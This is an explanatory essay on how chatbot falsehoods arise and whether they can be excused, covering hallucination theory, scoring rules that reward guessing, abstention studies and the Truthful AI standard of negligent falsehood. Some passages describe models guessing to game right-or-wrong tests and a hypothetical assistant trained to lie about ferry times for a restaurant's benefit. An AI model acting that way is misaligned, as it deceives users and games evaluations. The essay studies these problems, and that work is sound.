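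### Pretending that the assistant spoke

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless. According to the theories of meaning he relies on, words have meaning because of speakers' intentions, the conventions speakers follow, or the words' connections to things in the world. He thinks current chatbots meet none of these conditions. Yet someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets "Ouagadougou" has learned something.

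Mallory's solution is that chatbot users are playing a game of make-believe, usually without being confused about it. If someone tells you that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you imagine Italy as a boot to find out where a real town is. In the same way, users learn about the world by treating the chatbot as a character who tells them things.

In the make-believe, then, the assistant told the traveller that the ferry left at 18:40 and has the same excuse as the clerk, though in reality there was no assertion to excuse. But part of the excuse is true in reality too, because the software did open the operator's page, which listed 18:40. The traveller can use that fact to complain to the ferry operator.

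Williams and Bayne object that Mallory sees no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, except that a chatbot is a better prop for this kind of game. They think chatbots really are closer to being speakers. They may be right, but a chatbot could be much closer to a human speaker than a calculator is without being close enough to be blamed.

### Indifference to truth

In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) use "bullshit" in the sense that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made popular. Unlike liars, bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true. The paper calls bullshit "hard" if the speaker also tries to mislead people about what he is up to and "soft" if he doesn't, and argues that chatbot output is at least soft bullshit.

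The paper challenges the idea that a chatbot's errors could be innocent. Its outline describes hallucinating as "blamelessly" uttering falsehoods because of misleading input, which sounds very like the example of the wrong timetable, but the paper rejects this as a description of what chatbots do.

*AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an article in Scientific American, explains why. When Macbeth sees a dagger in the air, something has gone wrong with his eyesight, which normally shows him what is there. According to the article, ChatGPT "never tries to represent the world", so nothing special has gone wrong when it produces a falsehood, and it is bullshitting even when what it says is true.

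If so, the assistant lacks the general disposition to state only what it knows, which Williamson's secondary norm requires. Even when it opened the right page and copied the time, it would be like Bill, who paid what he owed without thinking of his promise. The official page would explain the assistant's answer, but the assistant would deserve no credit for it.

*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) makes an even stronger claim, that language models strictly speaking cannot "make mistakes", because their design and data determine exactly what they output. By the same argument, a clock that loses ten minutes a day could not be wrong, since its gears determine exactly what it shows. But it is wrong, because people make clocks to show the right time.

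The clock also suggests a reply to Hicks and his co-authors. They describe developers building chatbots by training a model to predict text and then having people judge whether its outputs are sensible speech. But developers can also reward a model for being correct or for sticking to its sources, and Butlin and Viebahn accept that this may give its outputs the function of describing things. This can happen without anything caring about the truth. If training has strengthened whatever leads the assistant to copy times accurately, its accuracy is not accidental. This comes close to meeting Heil and Boult's requirement that an excuse rest on a real ability.

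How well this reply works for current models depends on what their developers rewarded, and it may work for some tasks and not others. Developers can easily check whether an assistant has copied a time correctly, so they can easily reward it for doing so. But training can just as easily reward a made-up birthday if raters prefer confident answers or a scoring scheme gives no credit for "I don't know".

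The reply also doesn't show that a chatbot cares about anything. A clerk with no interest in the truth might still read timetables carefully because she loses pay for every mistake. If she repeats a misprint, most people would probably excuse her, so perhaps caring about the truth matters less than Hicks and his co-authors suggest. But she is a person, and we could have blamed her if she had been careless. Training may make an assistant as reliable as she is, but it doesn't follow that anyone could blame it.

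Hicks and his co-authors also worry that treating chatbots as agents will shift blame away from the people who make and use them. Calling the assistant's error "excused" carries the same risk, because it can sound as if nobody else is to blame.

### What a chatbot's "sorry" admits

If the traveller returned to complain, the assistant would probably apologise, but it might well do so whatever had gone wrong. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D’Cruz, 2025) describes a user who began a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that an earlier answer had cost him $130. Copilot said it was "really sorry to hear that" and then asked what the topic had been.

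In another of their examples, a chatbot running on a Llama model refused to link to its sources and suggested that links might infringe copyright. When the user objected, it replied that it "shouldn't have made any claims about copyright infringement or neutrality". A person who said this would be admitting that they had broken a rule.

Magnus and colleagues don't think a chatbot's words can be taken that way. Chatbots tend to apologise because a user has complained, whether or not the complaint is justified. So the apology is poor evidence that the assistant broke a norm, and it can't show whether the wrong timetable was an excused violation or a permitted error.

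Magnus and colleagues compare two kinds of apology. A full apology, which the philosopher Nick Smith calls "categorical", includes accepting responsibility, feeling regret and committing oneself to doing better. A rote apology, such as a bank's recorded "We apologize for the delay", has almost none of these features. They argue that chatbots can manage at most a rote apology, because chatbots aren't moral agents who can take responsibility or commit themselves to anything. Even if a chatbot does better next time, that doesn't show it had a change of heart.

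They also think make-believe is less useful here than for statements. You can learn something about ferries by pretending that the assistant told you a ferry time, but if you pretend that it is sorry, you mostly learn about an imaginary character.

They do allow that apologies could become informative if a better chatbot apologised more for serious mistakes and refused to apologise when it hadn't made one. Such an assistant could say that it should have mentioned the harbour notice if it had ignored it, and say only that the operator's page was wrong if it had repeated the misprint. The traveller would learn something useful from the difference, even if the assistant felt no remorse in either case.

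### Judging the answer and judging the speaker

We can judge an answer without deciding whether there is anyone to blame for it. "The last ferry leaves at 18:40" was false, but the page the assistant had read supported it. Both are true whether the assistant is a speaker, a partial speaker, a mouthpiece or a prop. Even if Mallory is right that its words were literally meaningless, we can compare what the traveller took them to mean with the time the last ferry left.

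Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, proposes a standard of this kind for high-stakes subjects. A system may flatly assert or deny something only if it can produce a certificate, a record of its grounds that auditors can check and the public can challenge. If the certificates support both sides or neither, the system must answer "Undetermined". Jülich says the standard doesn't depend on whether language models can assert.

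His main example is a chatbot that has to say whether a cabinet secretary was seriously corrupt. A citizen might accept a committee's finding that payments bought favourable lease terms, but still ask why the threshold for a serious case is $500,000. The certificate shows how the chatbot applied the threshold, but the institutions that set it must still defend it.

Ferry times wouldn't normally be high-stakes in Jülich's sense, but his rule shows how far one can get by judging only the answers.

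| Case | Was the answer true? | Did the assistant's sources support it? | What Jülich's rule would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong timetable | No | Yes | State 18:40 and show the page, if the standard accepts official pages |
| Lucky timetable | Yes | Only a page that was a year old | Depends on whether the standard accepts a page that old |
| Invented birthday | No | No | "Undetermined" |
| Ignored warning | No | One did, but a newer one contradicted it | "Undetermined", unless the standard says which source to prefer |

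The rule would allow the misprint, because a certificate shows that the system was entitled to give an answer, not that the answer was true. But the rule distinguishes the wrong timetable from the invented birthday without relying on blame, and that distinction is most of what people want from the word "excused" for a chatbot.

To judge the speaker, we would also have to show that the norm of assertion applies to the assistant and that people could fairly blame it for breaking the norm without an excuse. Williams and Bayne's view leaves room for this to be partly true, but they haven't shown that it is, and on Butlin and Viebahn's view it is false. Until someone settles the matter, it is safer to call the assistant's answer a well-grounded falsehood than an excused one. The developer may have an excuse or may have been careless, and the same is true of the ferry company employee who typed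 18:40 instead of 18:10.

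## How false answers arise and which had good grounds

Some of a language model's false answers have better grounds than others, whether or not a model can have an excuse. The grounds depend on how the model arrived at the answer. Users often can't tell which answers have better grounds, because a model can state an invented birthday as confidently as a misprint it copied from a source.

A model has two sources of information. It can reproduce much of what its training text contained, and it can use whatever is in the conversation, including web pages it has just opened. A false answer may repeat an error from one of these sources, or it may have no basis in either.

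### The dispute over "hallucination" and "confabulation"

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, criticise "hallucinating", "confabulating" and "bullshitting", the three most popular metaphors for chatbot errors. All three come from descriptions of human minds, whereas chatbots work by detecting probabilistic patterns in their training data, which makes them prone to factual mistakes.

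*Confabulation* (2024) explains that some writers prefer that word to "hallucination" because it doesn't imply that a model has sensory experiences or that anyone meant to deceive, and because it may be more considerate towards people with mental disorders. But many researchers use the two words interchangeably.

Researchers who distinguish between kinds of false answers don't agree on how to do it. In this reference, a confabulation is a false statement that nothing in the model's information supports and that often changes when someone asks again. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the word for nearly the opposite, an error that persists even when the question is reworded or the model's randomness settings are changed. It calls the other kind of error, where the model has the relevant information, a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a trick question about how many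 animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People readily answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

### Five causes of a false answer

The simplest cause is a wrong source that the model reports faithfully, as with the wrong timetable. Some technical definitions wouldn't count this as a hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) describes an earlier mathematical framework by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in which a "fact" is any statement that the source documents might contain. A model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates only if it can produce statements absent from Wikipedia, so repeating one of Wikipedia's mistakes doesn't count. Other definitions count every plausible falsehood. Choosing between these definitions is much like choosing between a non-factive norm and a factive one.

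Training data can also go out of date. Suppose an assistant says, without searching, that the harbour museum opens at nine. It did when people wrote the training text, but it now opens at ten. A clerk just back from a year abroad could make the same mistake. Both have good grounds for thinking the museum *used to* open at nine. Whether those grounds are good enough for a statement about today depends on how often such facts change. An old memory is good enough for a mountain's height but a poor basis for a ferry timetable, especially if the assistant could easily have looked the timetable up.

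Another cause is a widely repeated misconception. If thousands of pages claim that people use only a tenth of their brains, a model trained on them may repeat the claim. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, classify this as "garbage in, garbage out" and note that later training removes some of it. Many of those pages probably copied each other, which makes them weaker evidence than their number may suggest. The training text probably also includes pages that debunk the claim, and the more prominent those are, the more the answer resembles the one that ignored the harbour notice.

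The invented birthday is a guess at a fact that appeared rarely or never in the model's training data. In a real example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

Finally, a model can get a question wrong even though it usually gets it right, as a flustered clerk might say that the museum is closed on Tuesdays when she knows it is closed on Mondays. The model's own information supports a different answer, so the false one has no good grounds.

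| Cause | Example | Grounds for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful report of a wrong source | The ferry operator's misprint | Good, if the source is ordinarily reliable and nothing the model has read contradicts it |
| Outdated training data | The museum's old opening time | Good for facts that seldom change, poor for those that often do |
| Widely repeated misconception | People use a tenth of their brains | Moderate at best, and weak if corrections were prominent |
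| Guess at a fact rarely or never seen | The invented birthday | None, or almost none |
| Error despite holding the right answer | The museum's closing day | None, because the stored information pointed elsewhere |

Other errors fall outside this list. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. Language models receive text in chunks, here D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes letters hard to count. But a related model that reasons step by step got the right answer by spelling the word out. The question contained everything needed to answer it, so lack of information can't excuse this mistake.

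### Why true training text still leads to false statements

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will generally make some false statements even if it is trained only on true ones. A base model is what developers have after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and before they train it further to turn it into a chatbot.

The proof connects two tasks, producing a valid statement and recognising one. Producing is in a sense harder, because a model that produces only valid statements has in effect answered "Is this valid?" about everything it might have said. The argument runs as follows:

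1. Divide all the plausible statements on some subject into valid ones and errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones.
2. Set a test. Half of its statements come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random.
3. Use the language model to take the test. If it gives a statement a probability greater than 1 divided by the number of possible errors, count that as a verdict of "valid". Otherwise count it as "error".
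4. Compare how often these verdicts are wrong with how often the model produces errors when it generates text.

The result is a lower bound:

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (rate of wrong verdicts) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ

The result of the division is tiny for subjects like birthdays, where there are hundreds of wrong answers for each right one. The last term, δ, measures calibration by comparing the total probability the model assigns to the statements it classifies as valid with how often those statements occur. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

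A verdict can be wrong in two ways, and both lead to false statements. First, the model may pass an error as valid. If there are *E* possible errors, each makes up 1/(2*E*) of the test, but the model generates each error it passes with a probability of more than 1/*E*, which is over twice as much. Second, the model may reject true statements, giving them too little probability. If it is calibrated, most of the missing probability goes to errors.

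Suppose a model gets 10 per cent of the verdicts wrong on a test about birthdays. Each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If δ is 0.01, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.01, so at least about 18 per cent of the model's answers will be false.

This doesn't make false statements inevitable for every AI system. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could look up answers in a fixed database and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never be wrong, but it would predict ordinary text very badly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, also says that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because models can abstain.

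### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn spelling from its patterns and the capital of France from repetition, but it can't work out an obscure politician's birthday from her name. For arbitrary facts like this, Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of the training facts that appear exactly once. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

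Facts that appear only once in the training data matter, even though the model could have memorised them, because they indicate how many facts it never saw. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species she saw only once. Turing's method estimates about a 20 per cent chance that her next sighting will be of a species she hasn't recorded. If she had seen each recorded species many times, she could be fairly sure that few were missing.

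The full theorem subtracts correction terms from the 20 per cent. One of them is (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the guaranteed error rate is about 18 per cent. With a million, it is only about 8 per cent, so the simple rule works best for very large collections of text.

The rule also doesn't explain every made-up fact. Books and articles usually get many mentions, in reading lists and on their authors' web pages, yet models are notorious for inventing references. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of the work, Kalai and colleagues suggest the network may be a poor way to store such details. A database of titles would be more reliable.

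### How tests reward guessing

Further training should teach a model to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know the answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard tests discourage this. Most of them give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing is therefore always the better strategy, however poor the odds, because an abstention can never earn a point.

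In a review of ten influential tests, nine graded answers simply as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" could still score 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing factual errors could score 5 or 6.

The 2026 paper shows this effect in a comparison of two OpenAI models. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0 per cent. But o4-mini answered 76.8 per cent incorrectly and GPT-5-mini only 20.8 per cent, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the questions. Almost anyone choosing an assistant would prefer GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini scores higher on accuracy.

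This is good evidence that the tests reward guessing, but less direct evidence that they *cause* models to guess, because none of these experiments compared models trained under different scoring schemes. Kalai and colleagues instead argue, plausibly, that developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by test scores.

### Penalising wrong answers

Their remedy is to deduct points for errors and to tell the model so in the question. The question states a threshold *t*, such as 0.75. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is

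*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. Answering with 60 per cent confidence scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, while abstaining scores 0, so the model should abstain. Under right-or-wrong grading, the same guess scores 0.6 on average. The ferry clerk in the earlier example faced the same threshold when stating something she didn't know was three times as bad as withholding something she did.

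There are other ways to write the rule. The *Nature* paper's experiments gave credit for abstaining instead of deducting points for errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses smaller numbers with the same effect, and warns that the incentive doesn't ensure that a model accurately estimates its chance of being right.

| Scoring at *t* = 0.75 | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Average score for a 60% guess |
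|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6, so guess |
| Penalty for errors | 1 | −3 | 0 | −0.6, so abstain |
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.6, so abstain |
| *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.15, so abstain |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at *t* = 0.75 as 2. Its own formula gives 3, as does the later version. An assistant that read the paper and reported 2 would be repeating an official source, as in the case of the wrong timetable. But the formula is in the sentence just before, so the assistant could have caught the mistake with one simple division.

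Stating the threshold makes the test fairer, just as it is fairer to tell students whether they will lose marks for wrong answers. It also means developers don't have to agree on how harmful each kind of error is. But as the *Nature* paper acknowledges, real users rarely state a threshold. The traveller who asks about the last ferry doesn't add that he wants an answer only if it is at least 90 per cent likely to be right, so the assistant has to judge from the situation how much a mistake would matter.

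*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests that situation more directly. It tests commercial systems that look up documents before answering, without telling them the scoring rule. Each wrong answer loses 4 points, which puts the break-even point at 80 per cent. The test therefore measures how readily a product abstains in ordinary customer use, rather than how well it follows scoring instructions.

### "I could not have known"

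The lower bound does not excuse a model for giving a wrong birthday, because the theorem counts "I don't know" as a valid response. The model, trained on finite text, couldn't give the right date, but it didn't have to give any date. The clerk who made up a birthday has no excuse for the same reason.

The plea is much stronger in the case of the wrong timetable, because the assistant couldn't have known about the misprint on the page and had no reason to abstain.

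A speaker who follows the threshold rule will still sometimes say false things. Suppose an assistant faces 100 questions, has an 80 per cent chance of being right on each, and uses a threshold of 0.75. It should answer all of them, and about 20 of its answers will be false. Under this rule, as under a non-factive norm, a speaker should answer when her grounds are good enough. Yet each false answer loses 3 points, however good its grounds were. This fits McKinnon's view that truth is the goal of assertion while the norm is to pursue it sensibly. A defender of factive norms could say that false answers lose points because they violate the norm, and that the speaker is excused because she followed the rule.

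Training that rewarded guessing may explain why a model guessed instead of abstaining, but this sounds more like a complaint about whoever chose the tests than a defence of the answer. Someone might object that the model couldn't really have abstained. Students who guess in an exam do nothing wrong, since examiners know that they guess, and Kalai and colleagues say that models are in effect always taking a test, even when they are talking to a traveller who wants to catch a boat.

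Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave 1,000 short factual questions to 12 versions of small open models and stated the scoring rule in the prompt. With a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained 20 per cent of the time on average. On a subset of 500 questions, he added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", and the rate was 91 per cent. The models were therefore able to abstain, but they did so often only when given an explicit instruction.

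They weren't abstaining for the right reason, though. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made them abstain much more often, but the abstention rate changed by less than one percentage point. Without the line, a higher threshold made them abstain slightly *less*. Some versions declined a question at a low threshold and then answered it at a higher one, which makes no sense if their chance of being right stayed the same.

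Moon also told the small models how likely a candidate answer was to be correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the threshold and 0 means ignoring it, so the risk of being wrong hardly affected whether they said "I don't know". The larger commercial models in the *Nature* paper did better, and in all cases but one they abstained more as the threshold rose.

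### Whether the model had a usable warning

A clerk who makes up a birthday normally knows she is making it up. With a language model, researchers have to look in its answers or internal activity for some sign that the answer was unreliable.

One simple sign that an answer lacks good grounds is that it changes when the question is repeated. In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a measure of this in *Nature*, called semantic entropy. They ask a model the same question several times, group the answers by meaning, and calculate how widely the answers spread across the groups. A group containing a share *p* of the answers adds −*p* ln *p* to the score. Ten answers that all mean 14 March give a score of 0, even if some are written "March 14th". Six for 14 March and four for 2 June give about 0.67, and ten different dates give about 2.3.

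A high score is a good warning of confabulation in this reference's sense, and the score would have been high for Kalai's three birthdays. But a model that has learned a misconception may repeat it every time and score 0, and so will an assistant that rereads the same misprinted page. Giving the same answer each time therefore doesn't prove that the answer is true or even well grounded.

Models also make some errors steadily even though they know the right answer. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, developed a way to find errors made despite this knowledge, including ones that are not steady. They asked three open models each trivia question six times. If a model never gave the right answer, they classed it as ignorant. If it was right all six times, they counted it as knowing the answer and asked again in a different setting.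 They left out questions that the model got right only some of the time.

The new settings ranged from harmless to misleading. The mildest only added an instruction to be factual and precise, with one example. Another described a student named Bob who needed just two right answers out of four to pass a test. The most misleading put three other questions with wrong answers before the real question. Across all the settings, the models gave wrong answers to between 4 and 24 per cent of the questions they "knew". Even with the instruction to be factual, one model that had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal changed its answer to the Arctic fox.

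Simhi and colleagues added a line telling the models to be factual regardless of any issues in the text. This corrected between 9 and 51 per cent of the errors the models made despite knowing the answer, depending on the model and setting. It corrected at most about 3 per cent of the errors due to ignorance, since a reminder can't supply a fact the model never learned.

Researchers also tested whether a model's internal activity could reveal its errors. They trained simple classifiers to use this activity to sort answers into correct ones, errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge. The classifiers were right 60 to 70 per cent of the time in the harshest setting and about half the time in the others, compared with 33 per cent by chance. In a further test, a classifier given only the activity at the end of the question, before the model answered, could also predict errors despite knowledge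 to some extent.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can make errors with high certainty even on questions they can answer. This undermines the common assumption that a model will be uncertain when it is wrong. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors into four types, by whether the model knows the answer and whether it is certain. The most troubling type is a confident error on a question the model can answer, because these errors stay more consistent than others when the wording changes, and some general methods for reducing errors work badly on them.

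*HACK* also tests whether errors from ignorance really differ from errors made despite knowledge. The researchers altered the models' internal activity to try to make answers more accurate, which should help only if the model already stores the right answer. This reduced errors made despite knowledge by up to 22 per cent and errors from ignorance by less than 8 per cent.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers found a more specific mechanism by tracing activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models. By default, a group of internal features is active and leads the model to decline questions. Features that respond to familiar names suppress this group. The model therefore answered when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers switched on the features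 for familiar names, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

The same suppression can happen without anyone interfering when a name is familiar but the model has little else stored about the person. The invented birthday might arise this way, if the politician's name was just familiar enough to suppress "I don't know". *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) continues this work with ten open models.

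Some of these signals aren't warnings that the model itself could use. If a brain scan could show that a clerk was about to say "Tuesday" when she meant "Monday", nobody would conclude that she should have noticed. Similarly, a classifier trained on a model's activity shows that the information was there, but not that the model could act on it. But the developer may be able to build the classifier, or a check that asks the model twice, into the product.

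### Error and abstention rates in 2026

The *Nature* paper tested a check of this sort in February 2026 on four leading models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. It kept the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's published scores, which are rounded, so they may be off by a point or two.

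| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right with check | Wrong with check | No answer with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, so these aren't the error rates people would see in everyday use, and all four companies have since released newer models. But the models' ranking depends heavily on which score is used. Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest accuracy, yet it made fewer errors than GPT-5 or Grok 4 because it declined to answer a third of the questions.

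Companies have begun to report scores that penalise errors. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's testing, uses a "net score" that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 50 per cent. With the larger penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models in the *Nature* experiment scored below zero without the check, worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question, even though the prompts stated the rule.

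For three of the models, asking twice removed about two-thirds of the errors. Those were mostly answers that changed when the model tried again, so a second attempt could have warned of them. The check also lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by ten percentage points, which is why right-or-wrong grading discourages it. For Claude Opus 4.5 it removed only about a third of the errors, perhaps because the model had already declined many of the questions on which its answers would have changed. Each model had given the remaining wrong answers twice. Some may have been misconceptions from the training text and others confident slips, and we can't distinguish them by asking a second time.

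## Telling confabulation from negligent falsehood

The assistant that invented a birthday had no information about the date, while the assistant that ignored the harbour notice had just read the correct ferry time. A check for made-up answers alone would catch the first error but not the second. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard that counts both as violations but excuses the assistant that relied on a misprinted timetable.

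### What makes a falsehood negligent

Evans and colleagues begin with the aim that AI systems should not state falsehoods, but they think no one could enforce it in that form, because the people who check an AI system's statements often don't know which ones are false. So their standard covers "suspected falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false. The acceptable likelihood depends on the setting and on how confident the system sounded. A claim with a 60 per cent chance of being true might be fine as a guess but not as a flat statement.

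The system making the statement can't always know either. If all the information at the time pointed to the statement being true, it would be unfair to penalise the system for making it. A suspected falsehood is therefore negligent only if it was feasible for an AI system to recognise that it was too likely to be false. (Negligence in law is a separate matter.) An assessor has three things to weigh:

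1. The information the system had, including anything it could easily have looked up.
2. How well AI systems of the time understand the subject.
3. The standards of evidence for that subject, which may be stricter for legal information than for television recommendations.

The assessor should not consider why the assistant made the statement. The verdict is the same whether the assistant invented the birthday because its training rewarded guessing, because a company told it to sound confident, or because something malfunctioned inside the network.

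People usually care a lot about why someone said something false, but Evans and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably find out what an AI system believes or wants. A developer could exploit that by building a system nobody can interpret. They also describe a problem with rewarding systems for saying only what they believe. Suppose a shop's AI assistant is rewarded for saying that a hat blocks all ultraviolet light, and also for sincerity. It could earn both rewards by coming to believe the claim.

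Under this standard, a statement based on an outside source, such as the wrong timetable, is not negligent if there were good reasons to trust that source. If the source was itself an AI system, that system may have committed the negligent falsehood.

### Reasonable for whom?

DeRose's idea of secondary propriety also clears the assistant with the wrong timetable, if it can reasonably take itself to know things. He judges the case from the speaker's perspective, while Evans and colleagues ask what AI systems in general could have recognised. The two approaches usually give the same result, but they can differ.

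A cheap assistant that can't read text in pictures might open a ferry operator's page that lists the last sailing as 18:40. At the top of the page is a picture of a poster that gives the new time as 18:10. Nearly every other assistant on the market would have read the poster. This one doesn't know that the picture contains words, so it has every reason to think it knows the time. Its answer of 18:40 has secondary propriety, if an assistant's answers can have it at all, but it is also a negligent falsehood.

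Evans and colleagues would accept that result. They say the standard shouldn't depend on how capable a particular system is, because unscrupulous companies could then escape blame by releasing weak ones. Milić's version of secondary propriety, which judges speakers by the standards of competent speakers generally, might also condemn the cheap assistant. The two approaches differ most clearly if "reasonable" means reasonable given the speaker's own abilities.

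An answer can also lack secondary propriety without being negligent. Suppose a harbour restaurant has trained its assistant to give late sailing times so that people stay for dinner. The assistant opens the operator's page, finds the misprinted 18:40, and says 18:40, as it would have done whatever the page listed. The answer lacks secondary propriety because the assistant wasn't relying on the page. But it isn't negligent, because the information available to the assistant supported 18:40, and its motive doesn't count.

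The restaurant's answer is a lie by the paper's own definitions. Evans and colleagues define an AI "lie" as a false statement that a system has strategically selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards making it true. They want their standard to prevent such lies, but it misses this one. The loophole is fairly small, though, because on any day when the page is right, the assistant will contradict it and commit a negligent falsehood. An assessor who looked at several days' answers would soon notice this.

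### A cause and a failure

"Confabulation" describes the origin of a false statement that nothing in the model's information supported, while "negligent falsehood" describes a failure to meet a standard. A false statement can be one, both or neither, just as an electrical fire may or may not have been preventable.

| | Negligent | Not negligent |
|---|---|---|
| **Confabulation** | The invented birthday | The faded logbook |
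| **Not a confabulation** | The ignored warning | The wrong timetable |

The faded logbook is a new case. A historian asks an assistant to transcribe a ship's log from 1840. In one entry the ink has vanished completely, and the assistant fills the gap with "wind north-west". It gives the same reading with the same confidence every time. Every other leading system does the same, and nobody has found a sign that distinguishes the words these systems have read from the words they have filled in. Years later, someone photographs the page under ultraviolet light and finds "wind south".

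Nothing on the page supported "north-west", so this was a confabulation. But no AI system of the time could have recognised the problem, so it wasn't negligent.

Real examples of this kind are probably uncommon, because a lack of evidence is often a warning. An assistant that finds no record of a politician's birthday has a good reason not to state one. The logbook case is an example only because the assistant can't tell that it has found nothing, and it stops being one once people learn about the fault. From then on, a developer could have the assistant mark every reading from a faded page as doubtful, and an assistant that didn't would be negligent.

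The case of the ignored warning is the reverse. A test that only checked the answer against a source would pass it, because the operator's page did list 18:40.

### Five questions to ask about an answer

It helps to ask about an answer's truth, its support and the warnings against it separately, before asking who was responsible. A reasonable order is:

1. Was the statement false?
2. What supported it?
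3. Was there a warning that the system, or other systems of the time, could have used?
4. Could the system have abstained or hedged?
5. Who could have prevented the error?

| Question | Wrong timetable | Lucky timetable | Invented birthday | Ignored warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Support | The operator's current page | A page that was a year old | None | The operator's page, against a newer notice |
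| Warning | None | The age of the page | No record found, and probably a different date on each attempt | The harbour notice |
| Abstain or hedge? | It could have named its source, but had no reason to abstain | It could have given the page's date or looked for a newer one | It could have said "I don't know" | It could have given both times |
| Who could have prevented it? | The ferry company | Nobody needed to, but the developer could have required a current page | The developer | The developer, and the ferry company if it had kept its page up to date |
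| Verdict | Well-grounded falsehood | True, but perhaps too risky to state | Confabulation and negligent falsehood | Negligent falsehood |

The lucky timetable shows why evaluators should keep investigating even after finding that an answer is true. If ferry times often change from year to year, an unqualified statement based on an old page could be a suspected falsehood even though it turned out to be true. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could cancel a penalty if a suspected falsehood later proves true. That would be fair to the assistant, but a developer would still want to know that the assistant was relying on old pages.

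The fourth question rarely changes the verdict, because a chatbot can nearly always say "I don't know". It matters when somebody has removed that option. Suppose a travel company's app has a time field that the assistant can't leave blank. If the assistant finds no time and enters 18:40, the answer is as unsupported as the invented birthday, but most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the field.

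On the last question, Evans and colleagues distinguish the developer, the "principal" who deploys or instructs the system, and outside sources. An outside source's mistake normally excuses the developer and the principal, so an unrelated developer whose assistant repeated the ferry company's misprinted timetable would have made an innocent error. But if a developer or principal gives its own system misleading information, Evans and colleagues would treat that more like its own failure. If the ferry company ran the assistant on its own website and fed it the misprinted timetable, it couldn't defend the answer by blaming the timetable.

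### Who decides what was feasible

The standard depends on what counts as "feasible", and Evans and colleagues offer two ways to decide. One is to compare the system with other AI systems in the same situation. If an AI sales assistant claims that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light when it blocks only one kind, UVB, and nearly all other AI sales assistants would have been more accurate or said they didn't know, the claim was negligent.

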